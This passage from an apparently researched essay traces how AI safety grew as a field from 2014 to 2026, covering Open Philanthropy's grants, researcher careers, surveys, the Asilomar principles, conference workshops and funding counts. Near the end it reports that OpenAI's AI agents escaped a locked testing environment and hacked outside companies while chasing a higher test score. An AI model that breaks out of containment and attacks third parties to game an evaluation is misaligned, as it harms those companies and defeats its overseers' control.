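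Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and preferred a relationship that would help it react to many possible situations over a bet on one line of research.

Recruitment was also part of Open Philanthropy's argument for the OpenAI grant. It thought that leading AI companies would be essential for creating places to do technical safety research, especially if universities became less important. Such places would give researchers who wanted to work on safety better career options and lead other researchers to take the subject more seriously. The OpenAI grant might also help to employ the researchers that the academic grants were meant to produce.

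Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI was not very independent. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, largely because its technical advisers thought so. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and the advisers may well have been right about OpenAI's importance. But it would have been hard for anyone in that household to assess the grant to OpenAI impartially.

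Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was probably not working on the problems that mattered for superintelligence. He also argued that it would draw attention and money away from MIRI and FHI by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safety, and would eventually make it harder for such organisations to raise funds. His prediction about funding looks wrong for AI safety as a whole, given how much Coefficient Giving now spends on it. His objection to OpenAI's choice of problems is harder to dismiss, because someone who joined a company to work on safety could end up making its systems more capable.

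Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years to assess whether OpenAI was reducing the risks and whether the partnership was helping it do so. It does not appear to have published one. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

### Policy had no department to borrow

A student who wrote a thesis on how machines can learn human goals earned an ordinary doctorate in machine learning. She could present her work at the usual conferences and, if she lost interest in safety, take a well-paid job doing something else. Someone who wanted to study how governments should prepare for transformative AI had no such fallback, because no academic department taught the necessary mix of subjects.

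It was also harder to tell who was good at AI strategy than who was good at machine learning. Other researchers can rerun a machine-learning experiment, but a strategy for preventing an arms race between governments may never be tested, or may be tested only when it is too late to choose another. Established fields partly solve this problem with journals, supervisors and shared standards, but AI strategy had none of these.

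Dewey thought this work needed full-time specialists, so that nobody would have to invent a strategy "on the fly, in a panic at the last minute". He did not know how to train them, so he looked for people who were already doing well. Open Philanthropy gave FHI almost $2 million in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017)). It also talked to government groups, think tanks and companies, and made a few experimental grants to academics and others to see who would be productive.

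Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, had to find his own way into the field. He was doing a doctorate in science policy at Arizona State University when FHI hired him to study questions such as how openly developers should share AI research and how criminals or governments might misuse it. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and left in 2024 to work on AI policy outside the AI companies.

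More regular routes into AI policy came several years too late for a student who became interested in the field in 2016. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. GovAI, which began inside FHI, set up the fellowship that Catherine found so useful.

### Five careers

*Dario Amodei* worked on speech recognition at Baidu under Andrew Ng, a sceptic about AI risk, before moving to Google Brain. He joined OpenAI in 2016, became its vice-president for research, and left at the end of 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Olah and several other former colleagues, and he still runs it. Anthropic employs many safety researchers but also builds some of the most capable AI systems, so people who think recruitment sped up AI progress can also cite his career. No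 programme recruited him, since he was advising GiveWell before FLI awarded its first grant, but he did much to recruit others.

*Jacob Steinhardt* was a doctoral student at Stanford when he ran his FLI-funded summer school and co-wrote the 2016 agenda. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. There he helped supervise Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, in 2022. In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

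*Rohin Shah* began his doctorate in program synthesis, getting computers to write programs from a description of what the programs should do. He switched to AI safety in 2017 and moved to CHAI, where he started the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research in the field. He went to DeepMind in 2020 and now leads safety research there. Of the five careers, Shah's is the best evidence for the value of a university centre, because he changed subjects and CHAI gave him a place to work on the new one. His career also shows how universities lose researchers to companies, as does that of Anca Dragan, one of his supervisors at Berkeley, who later took charge of AI safety and alignment at DeepMind.

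*Noam Brown* had already beaten the poker professionals when he became one of the first doctoral fellows in 2018. He then joined Facebook's AI laboratory, where he helped build a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. In 2023 he joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before answering. He has been very successful, but mostly at making AI more capable.

Asya also tells the story of Marius Hobbhahn, who was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He began safety research in 2022, with a grant from an effective altruist fund, so a funder who checked on him in 2020 would have found no such work yet. Early in 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS, a programme that pairs new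 researchers with mentors. Later that year he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and he still runs it.

All five are well known, so their careers are easy to trace. People who attended a workshop and went back to their old jobs left much less of a record. The programmes also chose people who were likely to do well. Open Philanthropy picked the best seven of 180 applicants, so their later success partly reflects how well it chose.

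Counting fellows who would have gone into AI safety anyway can make a programme look much better value than it is. Open Philanthropy spent about $220,000 per fellow, so ten fellows would cost $2.2 million. If seven of them went into AI safety, the cost would appear to be about $314,000 for each. But if five of the seven would have done so without the fellowship, it would have added only two, at $1.1 million each. The seven and the five are invented, and nobody knows the real numbers. However, Open Philanthropy had the names of more than 170 unsuccessful applicants from 2018, and following the strongest of them would have given it a reasonable comparison.

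### What people said had influenced them

Open Philanthropy has come closest to measuring these influences. In late 2020, it asked 217 people who were doing or considering work on humanity's long-term future what had influenced them (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Rose thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, which makes the survey more relevant to these early efforts than the similar one from 2023.

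When the respondents named the most important influences on their careers, about 40 per cent of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign went to organisations, 30 per cent to conversations and other contact with particular people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to local groups and online forums. 80,000 Hours, FHI, university groups, and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky all did well on several measures. OpenAI did well on some measures, mainly because it employed some of the respondents.

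The credit given to particular people supports Dewey's emphasis on workshops and personal contact. A few individuals seem to have influenced as many careers as whole organisations did, so counting programme graduates would probably miss some of what mattered.

The answers depended a lot on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw a list of possible influences that included it, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and many probably hoped for funding from Open Philanthropy at some point.

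The sample was also far from typical of machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy invited mainly people whom it or its advisers already knew, and many of them worked on policy or on other risks. Only 39 per cent of the sample had a doctorate or were taking one (Rose, 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). Open Philanthropy would probably not have invited a machine-learning professor who took up safety after reading the 2016 agenda but had never heard of effective altruism.

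Both surveys complicate the idea that AI safety had to become respectable before it could recruit. In the 2023 survey, 37 of the 329 respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences, and 12 named Bostrom's. Yudkowsky seems to have brought in about three times as many of these people as Bostrom, even though academics had been reluctant to cite Yudkowsky and could cite the book by Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. But the 2020 survey found that organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, tended to get more negative reactions than others. Anyone they had put off completely would not have been in the survey, so the same essays may have recruited some researchers and driven away others.

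Newer programmes also have difficulty measuring their effects. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, found that at least half of the respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but warned that engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Thirty-two respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and thirty said it had strengthened their CVs. Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets the job.

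## What machine-learning researchers came to accept

Most machine-learning researchers never applied for a safety fellowship or joined a safety team, but the efforts of 2014 to 2017 could still have affected them by changing what their profession considered normal. Researchers might become willing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI in front of colleagues, their conferences might accept papers on the subject, and they might come to think that the dangers gave them duties, such as taking precautions or not racing one another. Some of these changes could happen without the others, since a researcher could discuss the dangers and review papers on them without thinking that she should do anything differently.

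Talking about advanced AI was already fairly common by 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and found that two-thirds had given at least a moderate amount of thought to when machines would outperform people at every task. Thinking about timing is different from thinking about the dangers, but researchers soon discussed the dangers openly too. The Future of Life Institute lists fifteen people, most of them AI researchers, who gave it interviews under their own names about a set of principles it published in 2017. One was Bengio, who had been a sceptic in 2015.

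### Safety at the machine-learning conferences

On 23 June 2016, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a one-day workshop in New York, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Large conferences choose such workshops from competing proposals, and each workshop's organisers then choose its papers. A student with a paper on an unusual subject can therefore present it under the conference's name without getting it into the main programme.

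Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP* (short for "call for papers"), asked for work on three aspects of reliability:

- *Robustness:* how a system can recognise strange or hostile inputs, and act cautiously when failure would be costly.
- *Adaptation:* how it can detect large changes in its surroundings, and what it should do in a radically new situation if it is unsure of its own objective.
- *Monitoring:* how people can judge for themselves whether a large system is still working well, and how they can step in if it isn't.

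The call gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. It referred to keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", the same two adjectives as in the 2015 open letter, but did not use the words "safety" or "superintelligence".

The six organisers were Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Dietterich, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. The call listed no funder for the workshop, but Steinhardt, Dietterich, Weller and MIRI all had FLI grants for other work. Two years earlier, it would have been surprising for MIRI staff to organise an ICML workshop with the president of AAAI.

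A second workshop followed at NIPS in Barcelona that December. Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined the organisers, while Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers left. In his September 2016 call for papers, Steinhardt was a little more direct, asking how to "safely build and deploy" autonomous systems when human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible. This is close to the problem called scalable oversight in the 2016 research agenda. CSER, which co-sponsored the workshop, counted 29 papers and said that such events "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue".

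The workshop returned to ICML in 2017. According to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, its three themes were now robustness, awareness and adaptation. "Awareness" meant noticing that conditions had changed or that a model's confidence might be wrong. It replaced "monitoring", so the summary no longer emphasised giving people the means to intervene. By 2019 organisers were willing to put "safe" in the title. An organiser reported for the Future of Life Institute (2019) that the SafeML workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, drew about 100 people. The workshop's papers ranged from a proposal for private regulators overseen by government to a method for blocking actions that a system predicts will be catastrophic.

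This is some of the better evidence that early field-building changed machine learning, because it happened within two years of the Puerto Rico conference, well before ChatGPT, and many of the organisers had come through field-building programmes. But the conferences may have accepted less than CSER thought. Engineers have always wanted reliable systems, and a committee could approve a workshop on reliability without any view about human-level AI. CSER described 29 papers as AI safety research, but some of the researchers who wrote them may have thought they were writing about ordinary robustness. If so, the organisers had got safety research accepted as ordinary research, the reverse of Open Philanthropy's worry that FLI's grants would go to ordinary research presented as safety.

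### Twenty-three principles

At its second big conference, in January 2017, FLI tried to get researchers to accept duties. It held the conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, so the choice of site implied that AI researchers had a similar responsibility.

Before the participants arrived at Asilomar, Future of Life Institute staff reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and tried to distil the list into principles, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The participants then worked on drafts in small groups. According to You On AI's *Asilomar AI Principles*, an online guide, a principle needed the agreement of 90 per cent of participants to make the final list, and 23 principles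 met that threshold.

The 90 per cent rule was less demanding than it sounds because it applied to each principle separately. If every principle had only just passed, the average participant would have rejected about two of the 23. The rule also favoured vague wording, since more people find something to object to in a precise commitment.

The principles state that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". They also say that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, and they oppose an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The section on the long term calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.

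The 2015 letter had not even contained the word "risk". By one count on the Future of Life Institute's website, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people signed the new text. Some may not have read to the end, but many researchers were now willing to sign a document that mentioned existential risk.

Critics had a strong case that the principles were unenforceable. FLI did not appoint anyone to decide whether a laboratory had broken a principle, and there was no penalty for breaking one. Violations would also have been hard to prove. A company could skip a test and say it had not been "feasible", and in 2017 there were no agreed safety standards for advanced AI that a company could be shown to have cut corners on. The biologists' precautions had more force because the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions of its grants in 1976, so a scientist who ignored them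 could lose funding.

The principle on racing was also the hardest for a single company to follow, because a laboratory that slowed down by itself might only let a less careful one take the lead. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies as being in much the same position. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each has a reason not to, and nine years of agreeing that racing was bad had not removed that reason for the companies.

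In 2020 NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society. It covered any kind of harm, including bias and surveillance, and researchers who studied those problems probably did at least as much to bring the requirement about as people worried about superintelligence.

### What researchers thought in 2016

Signatures come from people who choose to sign, so a survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the team kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered payment, and did not mention its content in the invitation.

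Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The question defined safety research broadly, as work on minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, so a respondent could want more of it without worrying about human-level AI.

The survey also included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked respondents what they thought of it.

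| Is this an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

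70 per cent thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 per cent must have held both views.

Few researchers shared Etzioni's view that there was no real danger. Far more agreed with Ng that it was not yet productive to work on it. This agrees with Karnofsky's impression, from his 25 conversations that spring, that there were fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. It also shows that having few strong sceptics meant little for recruitment, since most of these researchers were prepared to accept that the problem existed but leave it to someone else or to a later decade.

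Grace and colleagues compared the researchers who had not replied with those who had, and found them similar in most ways. They called the remaining differences small, but the non-respondents had about 65 per cent more citations on average and had been in the field for 11 years rather than nine. Eminent researchers, who do more than others to set a profession's norms, were therefore less likely to answer the survey. FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy had all supported the project, though the cautious answers about Russell's argument give little sign that the team was trying to please its funders.

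A larger limitation is that the survey began sixteen months after the Puerto Rico conference, and nobody had asked a similar sample the same questions before. It measures opinion in 2016 well, but it can't show how much of that opinion was new.

### Three more rounds

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The results of the latest round came out only in September 2026.

| Round | Authors invited | Responses analysed | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
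|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | about 70% |
| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The 2023 figure comes from the news site DailyAI, and the 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Most of the rise in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and while Grace was still surveying the same two conferences. The rise did not come from a belief that advanced AI was getting closer. In 2016, respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2059. Over the next two rounds the date moved up to 2042, yet support for safety research barely changed. If alarm at the speed of progress had driven that support,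 the forecast and the support should have changed at about the same time.

This is the most encouraging result in the surveys for anyone who thinks early field-building changed norms. Researchers had come to favour safety research while their forecasts stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the subject had become more respectable. But the change may also have other explanations. Between 2016 and 2022 companies put machine learning into products used by billions of people, and its ordinary failures, such as biased decisions, became much better known. The survey defined safety research so broadly that a researcher worried about any of these failures could have asked for more of it.

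The respondents were also different people each time. In 2016 the median respondent had been in the field for six years. By 2022 machine learning had grown enormously, and many respondents would have been students or schoolchildren in 2016. The rise may therefore reflect newcomers' different opinions rather than anyone changing their mind. Grace would have had to survey the same 352 people again to find out which it was.

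Comparisons with the last two rounds are harder still. In 2023 Grace added four publication venues, including two that cover AI more broadly, so a difference from 2016 may partly reflect who was invited. She wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions had stayed almost entirely identical, which largely rules out rewording as a cause. But the same answer can mean something different in a later year. Respondents say whether safety deserves more priority than it has now, and there was far more safety research in 2024 than in 2016, so someone who gave the same answer in both years was asking for more in the second. Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. In 2024, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098.

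As AI companies publish less of their research, surveys of conference authors miss more of the people who build the most capable systems. Portfolio reported that Grace's team thought these researchers were probably under-represented in 2024.

In 2023 the median respondent to Grace's survey gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was the same among those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace used this to show that a few especially worried respondents had not distorted the result. It also suggests that researchers didn't need much contact with the safety movement, or with Bostrom's or Russell's arguments, to arrive at that number, although 5 per cent is a round figure of the sort people give when they are unsure.

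By the end of 2024 the median answer to the survey's general question about the probability of extinction or a similar loss of human power had reached 10 per cent. Respondents still disagreed about what to do. Asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Only 9 per cent wanted a much slower pace, up from 5 per cent. In another survey, which put an open-ended question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Most of the profession seems to have gone no further than wanting society to do more safety research, a view that requires no action from the people who hold it.

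### From "pitfalls" to pacing

In June 2024, a small group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke publicly about the "serious risks" of their companies' technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A much larger group went further two years later.

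On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

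The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to build their successors. CNN's headline overstated the request. Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

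The 2015 letter asked only for more research. The people who signed in 2026 asked a government to help create a way to restrain their own employers, presumably because they believed that AI might soon advance too fast.

The technique was partly the same, however. The request was conditional, so a researcher who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could still sign, just as Etzioni could in 2015. Signing was not obviously brave, either. Amodei was the head of his company, and OpenAI issued a statement agreeing that the world might at some point need to pace the rate of AI advancement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the statement.

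Someone who had never heard of FLI could have signed this letter because of events after San Juan. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

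The letter therefore can't show that AI researchers would have been less worried in 2026 without the early efforts. It may show that some people involved in those efforts were later in a position to respond. Sutskever had signed the 2015 letter and given feedback on the 2016 research agenda, which Amodei had co-written. Both were now running AI companies, so their signatures mattered much more than they would have in 2015.

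But this influence came more through recruitment and careers than through a change in the profession's norms. Anthropic's founders included people who had long worried about AI, and the company has attracted many more. Its employees who sign such a letter may have held that opinion before they were hired. Signatures from Meta, whose AI research LeCun led for years, are better evidence that the concern had spread to people who had not sought it out.

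## How much the field grew and how much of that these efforts caused

Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2014, and they have far more money. The growth is hard to measure because people who have tried have defined AI safety differently. It is even harder to tell how much of the growth would have happened without FLI, Open Philanthropy and the others.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar made the best estimates for the early years. He wrote them up for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and AI Impacts also published them as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

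| Year | Estimated spending | Growth | Main sources of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% | MIRI and the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% | FLI's grants and company hiring |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% | New university centres |

Farquhar called the forecast "a very loose guess". It left out Bengio's laboratory and FLI's second round of grants.

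He counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, going by how they described themselves or how people in the field described them. If an organisation also did other things, he counted only part of its budget. He left out researchers who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and everyone who worked on near-term AI policy. These rules are sensible for measuring the safety community, but the growth they measure depends partly on labels. For example, he would have started counting a professor who had spent ten years proving programs correct once the professor accepted a grant from FLI.

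At the end of 2016 the field was still tiny. MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. That makes 11 to 14 full-time equivalents at the four best-known organizations.

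Farquhar had no budgets for the companies' safety teams, so he estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. This method can exaggerate growth when people change jobs. If someone who had been living on a $30,000 grant joined OpenAI, the field's spending would rise by $270,000 without the field gaining a researcher. Several key people moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. The distortion is smaller for those who left MIRI, whose total budget came to $250,000 per research fellow. Farquhar also thought a researcher could conceivably be worth ten times as much at DeepMind as elsewhere, in which case the higher spending would not exaggerate growth.

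### Later counts of people, money and papers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. Its author had estimated 400 in 2022. The estimates for each organisation were intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. Some of the increase comes from better counting, because the 2025 list included more organisations.

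The same analysis found that the number of technical researchers had grown by 21 per cent a year since 2010, which is probably too low. The author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, and so counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This put the whole field at about 50 people in 2015. A commenter who had been around at the time remembered at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years would be about 35 per cent a year.

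Funding has grown faster. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One of its grants, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is about 24 times FLI's entire first round.

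Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders with a combined forecast of about $1.85 billion in giving for 2026. This total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Forecasts for individual funders can change a lot between editions. Longview Philanthropy's fell from $350 million in an earlier edition, *AI safety funder bulletin*, to $200 million in the later one.

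These totals aren't directly comparable with Farquhar's. He tried to count money when researchers spent it, and he included company teams. The recent figures cover donors' gifts and commitments and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

Counts of papers depend most on how the field is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, explained in *How we define AI safety tools* that it had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed. It chose a very broad one, and its *The state of global AI safety research* mentions algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the themes covered. Using that definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled, but safety made up only about 2 per cent of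 AI research, the same share as in the previous edition.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a much narrower definition, centred on advanced AI and misalignment. It used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
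| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences so far) | 999 | 8.3% |

About 91 per cent of these papers date from 2024 or later. The early numbers may be too low, because the categories include subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), which has become much more common with language models. A 2019 paper on a similar problem might have used different words, and the classifier might have filed it under reliability. The counts also leave out workshop papers and blog posts, where much early safety research appeared. Even so, growth from nine papers to 999 is too large for changes in vocabulary to explain most of it.

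### FLI's share of the growth in 2016

Farquhar's figures make a rough attribution possible for one year. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. On grants of about $7 million, spending in 2016 was therefore

0.37 × $7 million ≈ $2.6 million

Spending across the field rose by $3.28 million that year, so FLI's grants would have paid for roughly four-fifths of the rise.

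This figure is too high even as accounting. The awards total $6.7 million, of which $1.5 million went to Bostrom's strategy centre, which Farquhar counted under FHI. If the recipients of the other $5.2 million spent 37 per cent of it in 2016, they spent $1.9 million, or 59 per cent of the rise. The centre had already begun spending in 2015, so only its budget growth in 2016, about $370,000 by Farquhar's figures, counts towards the rise. Including it brings FLI's share to about 70 per cent. Most of the rest of the rise was the cost of new safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI.

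FLI did not necessarily cause all the work it paid for. FHI was already studying AI strategy, and Farquhar's estimate for its spending outside the new centre fell by $100,000 in 2016, so some of its existing work may simply have moved. Let *c* be the share of FLI-funded work that would not have happened otherwise. FLI then caused

0.70 × *c*

of the year's growth. Open Philanthropy's evaluation gives some idea of *c*, with nine promising projects that probably needed FLI's call for proposals and eight awards for work that might well have happened anyway. If *c* was between a third and two-thirds, FLI caused roughly a quarter to a half of the growth in 2016. Nobody has measured *c*, and this range also assumes that Musk would not have given the same money to AI safety by another route.

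FLI's grants explain almost none of the growth in 2015, when spending nearly doubled before most grantees had spent anything.

On the other hand, the estimate may miss some of FLI's influence. Farquhar expected that researchers trained on FLI projects would become available to larger centres as the grants ended. Anyone who then joined CHAI or DeepMind would be counted under that organisation's budget in later figures. The Puerto Rico conference may also have made companies more willing to hire safety researchers, without FLI paying them to do so.

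Making AI safety respectable may also have cost MIRI some donations. At the end of 2016, Peter noticed that donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated, although its concerns had become more respectable. He suspected that people had given more readily when MIRI and mainstream AI researchers looked like two opposing tribes.

None of this is strong evidence about the field's size today. FLI's first round of grants was less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The early grants could have had a large lasting effect only if the people they brought in recruited others who would not have come anyway. That assumption also made a large difference in the invented field of ten researchers.

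### The book, or the conference?

"Superintelligence" came out in 2014, just before the growth began. Peter thought the book had done more to change attitudes than MIRI's shift towards the methods that mainstream researchers expected to lead to human-level AI. By 2016, he found one of MIRI's talks hard to distinguish from a safety talk by a mainstream AI researcher.

The timing fits, but the conference in San Juan took place only a few months after the book appeared, so annual spending figures cannot separate their effects. Asking people why they joined the field is more informative. *How to become an AI safety researcher* interviewed safety researchers about what had influenced them. Three named Bostrom's book as particularly important, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours.

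In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents to rate 34 organisations, publications and discussion groups, then converted the ratings into points. None received more than 10 per cent of the points. Respondents could also name other influences, and only about half of the most important ones were clearly connected with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The others included a naturally altruistic character and at least one respondent's mother. Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people it or its advisers knew, so the movement's influence on the whole field was probably smaller than its influence on the respondents.

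### Progress in AI and company hiring

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. The victory could have persuaded researchers that advanced AI was close enough to worry about, but it came too late to explain the growth in 2015 or the grants FLI awarded that July.

The broader success of deep learning is a more plausible rival explanation. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, recalled that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. If progress was drawing people into safety, it would probably have drawn deep-learning researchers first, yet only two projects in FLI's first round centred on deep learning. This evidence against the explanation is weak, though, because the small grants may have put those researchers off.

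Companies also had commercial reasons to want reliable systems. But if they had mainly wanted better products, they could have recruited ordinary machine-learning engineers. In 2016 several of their new safety researchers came instead from MIRI, FLI and FHI, so the early teams owed something to the existing safety community. Hiring these researchers did not, however, bring anyone new into the field.

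### Language models

Krueger has argued that most researchers who took up alignment did so for practical reasons. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes years of meeting students at AI conferences who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model with many abilities that only skilled users could draw out, and methods for making a model do what people want became commercially valuable. According to Krueger, interest in alignment surged from that year, and most of the newcomers did not take the danger of extinction seriously.

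The conference papers fit Krueger's explanation better than his dates. A surge that began in 2020 should have produced many papers by 2022, when there were only 48. The sharpest rise came in 2024, about when papers would appear if researchers had started their projects after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which ChatGPT significantly changed participants' views of progress towards human-level AI. Krueger may still be right that many researchers became interested earlier without publishing on the subject at these conferences.

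Authorship is the best evidence that most of the later growth came from outside the community that the early funders had built. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one. Papers without such a link rose from four to 804, which accounts for about 85 per cent of the increase.

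It does not rule out an indirect effect, because a professor who read the 2016 agenda as a student and later funded her research with an ordinary government grant would count as an outsider. The search also missed perhaps a tenth of the organisational links.

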